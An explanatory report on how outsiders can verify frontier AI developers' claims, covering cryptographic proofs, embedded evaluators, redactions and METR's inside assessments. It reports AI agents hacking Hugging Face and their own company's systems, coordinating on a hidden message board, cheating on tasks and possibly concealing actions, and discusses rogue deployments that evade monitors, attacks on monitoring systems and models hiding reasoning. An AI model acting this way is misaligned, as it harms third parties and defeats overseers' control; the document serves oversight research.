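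Even if rerunning is as practical as those results suggest, a developer that knows how much difference the auditor allows can look for computing to skip within that limit. One shortcut is to ignore the parts of a long prompt that matter least to the answer. Song measured how much computing an ideal version of this shortcut could save on a small model without changing the results by more than rounding does. With prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it saved 34–55% when the auditor saw only the outputs of each step. Customers would be paying for work the developer had not done, though their answers might barely change.

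Another solution is to make honest reruns match exactly. Solberg's whole-number model does this, because its arithmetic gives the same result on every machine. If two parties disagree about a result, a referee can repeatedly halve the range of steps to find the first one where their records differ. Even with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds, and the referee has to repeat only the disputed step. The method works only if at least one of the two parties is honest.

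Customers of a closed model cannot directly check it by rerunning requests because, as Song points out, they have neither the weights nor any hidden instructions the developer adds to the prompt. They have to trust whoever does the rerunning. Zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of requests would remove the need for that trust. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 46 minutes on one H100, so computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to spot checks of requests this short. But under the default setting, those proofs would verify only one token per request.

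Researchers are also developing proofs that require less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider the computation required by existing systems prohibitive. In Song's design, the ordinary floating-point model keeps running, and the developer later proves only a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. The sample has to be larger than the formula above suggests because no auditor draws it, so a dishonest developer could keep generating proofs in private until a sample happened to miss the false calculations.

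Song's design makes 105 random checks on each of three groups of calculations. If half of the calculations are wrong, the chance that all 105 checks miss them is 2^−105. Song allows for 2^64 attempts to get past the checks, which raises the chance to about 2^−41, still negligible. By default, the design tolerates errors in just under half of the work, on the reasoning that switching to a cheaper model would make nearly all of it wrong. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof that the design's fastest version hides the weights is unfinished.

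### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular input. It would catch the substituted answers that auditors often missed in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. It does not show whether the answer is true or the model is safe, and a proof can be valid even when the answer helps someone build a weapon.

Proofs can also cover test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer can prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on a benchmark. Customers who receive proofs based on the same commitment know that the model answering them is the one that achieved that score. But the proof does not show that the benchmark was a good test, or that the developer reported every version it tried.

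As in an enclave, the hidden instructions and the filters around the model can change even when the weights are fixed. Song's design also commits to the instructions, but a proof about the main model does not show that separate filters were switched on.

The developer could also use other models without attaching proofs. Anthropic's proposed uses, as listed by Razzaq, include a rule that developers may serve only approved models. To enforce it, a regulator would also have to know where all the developer's computers are and what each is doing, because no proof covers a computer that the developer leaves out.

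Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development by confirming that certain hardware is answering customers' requests. But Song notes that such a proof shows only that the developer holds a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU performed it or when. A regulator would have to compare the amount of proven work with each machine's capacity to find out whether there was time left for secret training.

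### Proofs about training

Many process claims concern what happened before the model was finished, including what data it was trained on. A developer can commit to its training data by fingerprinting each document, combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and publishing that one. To prove that a document is in a collection of a billion, it needs to reveal only about 30 other fingerprints. If it sorts the fingerprints before combining them, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing two adjacent fingerprints that the document's own would fall between. These proofs work only for exact copies. Changing one word of a benchmark question changes its fingerprint, so a developer that trained on the altered question could still truthfully prove that the original was absent.

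The developer must also prove that it trained the model on that collection and nothing else. ZkAudit did this for its small models. It could then give proven answers to an auditor's questions about the secret data, such as whether it contained certain copyrighted images. This kept the weights and data secret but revealed the model's architecture.

Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a frontier model. Training processes trillions of tokens and also calculates how to adjust the weights after each batch. If proving it added 72 times the original cost, as FlashProve does for running a model, the proof for a $100 million training run would cost $7.2 billion.

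An auditor could instead rerun a random sample of training steps from saved weights. This would probably expose a developer that had lied about most of its training, but it is a poor way to find a small change. Che and colleagues needed no more than 16 training steps to restore dangerous knowledge to a small model. If a developer hid 16 such steps in a run of 100,000, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding any of them.

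## The terms on which outside evaluators work

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator could look for hidden training steps in the company's computing records and ask the engineers what they ran. No law yet requires a developer to admit one, so the two sides have to agree on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, who controls publication and how to prevent leaks.

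### Promises and contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators. They would have "ongoing, employee-like access", in the words of the proposal's central passage, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as their developer intends, including during training. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

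According to Reuters, Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The terms that have since become public support that account, because both companies have kept a say over redactions.

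Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes stresses that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be correct if METR decides its own conclusions and Anthropic can remove some of the evidence.

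The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits of AI companies in general.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Recommended by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Standard terms should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor |
| Who pays | METR's donors, though AI companies give it free use of their models | Auditors should disclose financial ties and depend less on the companies they audit |
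| What the evaluator may see | Roughly what an employee can see | Model internals, training processes, computing use, governance records and staff, as far as the audit requires |
| Who controls publication | METR writes the report, and Anthropic can redact non-public information | The public gets a summary or redacted report; the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one |
| How they prevent leaks | Company equipment and workspace, plus METR's own security rules | Strict confidentiality agreements, on-site reading by part of the team, and gaps between jobs in industry and auditing |

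### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts consider this a threat to independence. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. A company can also influence the findings without asking anyone to change a report, by choosing an evaluator whose methods are unlikely to find much.

METR limits one source of pressure by avoiding AI companies' money. It takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. According to its fundraising page, it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has still found many other donors, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

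METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, and this can be worth a lot of money. When a thief got hold of one of METR's accounts in 2026, the stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices. METR would also lose most of its access to a company's internal information if that company stopped cooperating. It has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement, but it could not read Anthropic's training records without Anthropic's cooperation.

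Gyges thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with a comparable relationship to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

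The last objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei's essay compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end METR's access, and the main consequence would be having to explain the decision to people who had read the pledge. Social ties matter less if METR publishes enough for others to check its judgement, so the right to publish matters more when the company has chosen the evaluator.

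Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

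With pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developers could assign the evaluators. An evaluator would then be less likely to lose its next job over a harsh report on one developer. In its October update, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to withstand losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology.

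OpenAI's choices show how loosely companies can use the word "evaluator". Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's part to contract work, because Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a customer who wants an independent assessment of OpenAI should give more weight to the other three.

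### Employee-like access and narrower access

Evaluators want to work inside AI companies partly because many used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss damage during internal use and gaps in a company's monitoring. Apollo Research adds that models may detect that they are being tested, and so may not behave as they normally would.

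All of this supports access to records and staff during development, but it does not settle how wide that access should be. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. In November OpenAI offered its four evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The long list includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Even so, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

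The projects themselves are quite specific:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
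- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Critics of narrow access underestimate the case for it. A team with six weeks and a clear question may learn more than a team that can open any file but doesn't know which ones matter. The team with narrow access also sees fewer secrets that are irrelevant to its work. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so OpenAI does not dictate every test.

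Narrow access is adequate for checking a specific claim, but poor for finding out which claims the company has avoided making, because evaluators cannot follow a lead beyond the agreed subject. If a model misbehaved in a smaller training run, METR might never hear of it, and a favourable report on the largest run would not cover it. An employee could hear about the problem from a colleague and look it up.

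### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, works at AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in the enclave test of Gemini.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular AI system and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
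| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the relevant systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

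Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system covers every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description of the system and test the part the company showed them. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the engineers and compare the list of monitored agents with other internal records. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that the company could not have hidden a group of computers running unmonitored agents. That would probably require evidence the company does not control, such as electricity use or records from the hardware.

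Employee-like access should help evaluators reach AAL-2, since they can question staff and see records that a company would not normally report. It is not enough for AAL-4, because a company can deceive its employees too, and many employees know little about projects outside their own team.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A four-month pilot can establish what was true during those months, but someone has to keep checking afterwards. They think periodic reviews are enough for parts of a company that change more slowly, such as its safety culture.

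### Who decides what the public reads

METR published its approach to transparency on 14 October, the day after the Reuters report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how that approach worked in practice. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was entitled to say that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

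METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

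An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, withheld much less information. It involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The subject probably explains much of the difference. The November report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and few things would interest a rival laboratory more.

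An invented example shows what readers lose. Suppose an evaluator concludes that AI tools have doubled the pace of a company's research. Its best evidence is a set of experiments in which a new training method, found by an AI agent, reached the same result with half the computing power. A rival would love to see those experiments, so the company removes them. The report could then take one of two forms:

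- "AI has doubled the pace of research, according to interviews with staff."
- "AI has doubled the pace of research. Interviews with staff support this, but our main evidence was a set of experiments that the company asked us to remove."

Readers of the shorter version would think that the whole case depended on interviews. METR's right to disclose redactions lets readers of the longer version avoid that mistake, but they still cannot check whether the evaluator interpreted the experiments correctly. For example, a human researcher may have already suggested the method, in which case the AI agent deserves much less credit.

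Apollo Research has similar terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes. It will publish two reports, including the questions it was unable to assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

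OpenAI's rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo Research cannot publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule is understandable, since an engineer may misremember a date or speculate about another team's work. But some important facts exist only in people's memories. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning in a meeting, and nobody had written it down, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report. Readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. If it also declined to confirm many harmless remarks, readers could not tell which refusal mattered.

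The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavourable is also hard to enforce. An embarrassing fact is often confidential too, so the company can cite confidentiality as its reason. OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution, but readers would have more reason to trust a redaction if a neutral person had compared the redacted version with the original.

### How evaluators could leak secrets

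Reuters' sources say developers fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. They have good reasons to worry. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff could learn secrets from several competitors. Even without copying a file, an evaluator could save a rival months of work by mentioning a training method that failed.

Evaluators are also targets for theft. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its precautions, which included ongoing advice from outside security experts and security tests and audits at least once a year. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that had occurred since February.

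In March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the program, which AI had largely written, silently switched off the login check. An attacker got in, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and used the key for three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its experiments normally use a lot of computing and nobody was paying for this account. The key gave access only to public models.

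The May incident came closer to exposing real secrets. Attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, scanned METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to search a database of unpublished evaluation data, which mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. The attackers tested this entry point but apparently did not find the flaw, which an independent security researcher later found and reported. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

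These incidents justify strict rules about where evaluators keep a developer's data, but they are a much weaker reason to control what evaluators write. A thief who broke into METR's database would get the original material, even if Anthropic had removed parts of it from the published report. Keeping the files on the developer's own machines addresses theft more directly, and both companies are moving that way. Anthropic supplies METR's equipment, and OpenAI's protocols call for a secure environment on its premises.

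Reuters lists two further measures that the companies and evaluators have discussed. One is to have employees watch the embedded teams as they work. This might deter copying, but it would also show the company what the evaluators suspected, and other employees might speak less freely with a colleague watching. A log of which files each evaluator opened would provide some of the same protection, especially if the company could read it only after a suspected leak.

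The other measure would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This precaution is reasonable, but it would require more evaluators in a field with few experts. If four laboratories each wanted a team of six, they would need 24 people instead of six who moved between them. Evaluators would also lose the chance to notice that one company's safeguards were much weaker than another's. The rule would have to include a cooling-off period after each assignment, since people remember what they have seen. OpenAI's protocols include such periods.

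### The case for public evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should produce new evidence, as scientists do, instead of mainly verifying what companies say.

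Cotra expects three benefits from making that evidence public:

1. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it. They find it legally and socially difficult to share such details in private.
2. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development.
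3. Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

The third benefit is directly relevant to how companies choose and pay their evaluators. A developer gains little by hiring a lenient evaluator if other experts can see that the tests were too easy. EconoTimes reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders cannot repeat a test if the company has removed the description of how it worked.

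The first benefit is harder to reconcile with trade secrecy. A description detailed enough for a rival to copy a safety method may also help the rival train a more capable model. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions in November. It is a safety argument as well as a commercial one if faster competition leaves everyone less time for precautions. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any useful fact about how a frontier model works.

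Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property and that readers must trust evaluators not to lie. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks careful readers could interpret the incident about as well as its investigators could. That is a sensible target for other reports, and meeting it does not require publishing every file.

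Several compromises would preserve more of the evidence than a choice between publishing and deleting it. In the invented example, the evaluator could report that the new method halved the computing cost without explaining how it worked. It could publish the details a year later, when rivals would gain less from them, though by then it might be too late for the public to act on them. Or a second evaluator could read the full experiments and say whether it agreed with the first. Brundage and colleagues propose giving some regulators the full report, which would add readers whom the company had not chosen.

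Letting a company correct mistakes is different from giving it editorial control. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions. METR showed its August security post to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes. Readers have little reason to object to this kind of review if the evaluator decides which corrections to accept.

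### Accrediting auditors

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI evaluator, though California has passed a law to register people who sell AI audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work, and the government would approve its standards.

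Accreditation would partly solve the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. A developer could still choose among accredited evaluators but could not hire an unqualified one, and an auditor who wrote a dishonestly favourable report would risk losing every client. Staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing and certification company UL Solutions helped write the paper that proposes this, and many of them would benefit from growing demand for audits.

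Cotra's argument suggests that accreditation can achieve only a limited amount for now. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed rules, but AI researchers do not agree on what evidence would show that a model is under control. An official certificate could make a weak test look authoritative. Brundage and colleagues partly share this concern and warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

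An accrediting body could begin with what it already knows how to check. It could examine an evaluator's security, technical skill and financial ties, and require every report to disclose limits on access and redactions that affected the findings. It could wait to define a safe model until there is enough evidence to support a definition.

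## What evaluators with inside access have reported

Since October 2025, METR has published a series of assessments based on information that AI companies keep from the public. In five of them, readers can compare what METR saw with what the companies withheld, and METR's conclusions with the companies' own.

| Subject | When | What METR saw | What readers do not get | METR and the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
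| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | August to October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Short marked passages and Anthropic's answers to a checklist | Agreed that the risk was low |
| Automated research, in Anthropic's February 2026 report | Published May 2026 | The report and some non-public material | Much of the internal evidence behind the report | Agreed on the risk, but METR found the argument inadequate |
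| Rogue AI agents at four companies | February to March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning text, company information | Details that companies removed or made anonymous | No single company claim to compare |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Six days in July and August 2026 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Some technical details and the exact wording of much of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI's own report drew on the inquiry |
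| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Agreed that the risk was low, but METR thought Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold |

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the unredacted draft on 20 August and Anthropic's internal critique of it soon afterwards. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that no training had silently reduced the models' dangerous abilities.

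One item on the checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. If training penalises the model for writing about misbehaviour, it may learn to misbehave without writing about it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An outsider who could only query the finished models would have had little chance of discovering this.

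METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed, so Anthropic let it interview staff who had not seen the official answers. Such interviews are a good way to expose a misleading answer, but METR had done only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, though one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

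Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions publicly, including whether the stated reasons for them were sound and whether they affected any disagreement between Anthropic and METR. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. It recommended that Anthropic summarise one removed passage, about differences in ability between models, and Anthropic did so in the final version. California's law on frontier models does not provide for an outside party to compare the full and published texts in this way.

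An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR still thought that Opus 4 could in theory have harmful habits that never appeared in its reasoning, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes.

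The next year METR was more critical of a different argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report called the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

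METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It accepted it because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The absence of such reports counted as evidence only because customers had been using Opus 4.6 for some time. An evaluator judging an unreleased model would not have this evidence and would depend more on the company's argument.

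The February report also withheld evidence from readers, though it contained no redactions that METR was asked to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, and that METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A right to disclose redactions does not help much if a company never puts the evidence in the report. METR published both its original and its updated review, so readers can at least see how its assessment changed as Anthropic prepared corrections. It had also published two versions of its March 2026 review of a sabotage report on the same model.

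### Four companies and a silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The study ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the full reasoning text, and information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to stop.

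The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, METR let it leave the exercise without public notice.

The option to withdraw can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose six companies join and two leave after METR finds serious gaps in their monitoring. The published report would accurately describe the other four, and readers would think the industry safer than it is. In the real pilot, readers know which four companies finished but not whether a fifth dropped out. METR could remove this doubt by naming the participants before work begins, although some companies might then refuse to join.

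METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with AI companies affected the silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It says it also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal caution only if the evaluator also leaves out weak claims that flatter the company. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

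METR has also carried out narrower tests that depend less on its judgement. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In another, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Such findings are easier to settle than disagreements about overall risk, because the company can confirm them by repeating the attack.

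### The Hugging Face inquiry

In late July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

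The inquiry did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The end date made sense for the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended by then, but agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems afterwards. The investigators could therefore explain much of what had happened, but could not determine whether OpenAI had prevented it from happening again.

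The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. One reader of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected in a comment on the forum LessWrong that this seemed to rule out experiments that change one condition at a time. For example, many agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. With access to the model, the investigators could have replaced those tasks with solvable ones and checked whether the agents still cheated.

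On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. To test whether the new set was complete, METR used the unauthorised message board through which the agents had communicated. The investigators took 100 of its messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the agents in the transcripts had written only 80% of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no identifiable author. The investigators concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

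OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this test would not have revealed an agent missing from both. But the test is much better evidence than the company's assurance, and other evaluators could use the same method wherever two sets of internal records should match.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the break-in. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the AI readers had lied. Using a rival developer's model would have meant sending OpenAI's data to a competitor. A capable open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines could have avoided that problem as well as the reliance on a model involved in the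 break-in.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced the editing. By contrast, it did not change the tone of its 2025 report when Anthropic reviewed it. METR stands by its findings, but readers cannot tell how the first draft differed.

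The outside investigators' discoveries are hard to separate from what OpenAI already knew. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigators found about 700 attacking agents, not the one or two previously believed. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already described the secret message board at a conference on 5 August. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, and acknowledges that their work informed its analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

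Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the break-in. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser. California's reporting rules did not cover the incident, so the public learned as much as it did largely because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a better one, models could improve too quickly for the people who are supposed to check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

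Anthropic showed METR information that would be extremely valuable to a rival. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in October.

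The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast that score had risen in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 means that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, for example by 19 points a year instead of 10. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

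Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks alone are therefore good evidence of some acceleration but not of a doubling. Most of the METR team concluded from all the evidence that progress on clearly specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

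Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then returned to its old pace. Data from released models alone left that possibility open. He also notes that the unreleased models' scores raised an earlier published estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa is more cautious, saying only that the scores made a lasting change look more plausible. To place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using each model.

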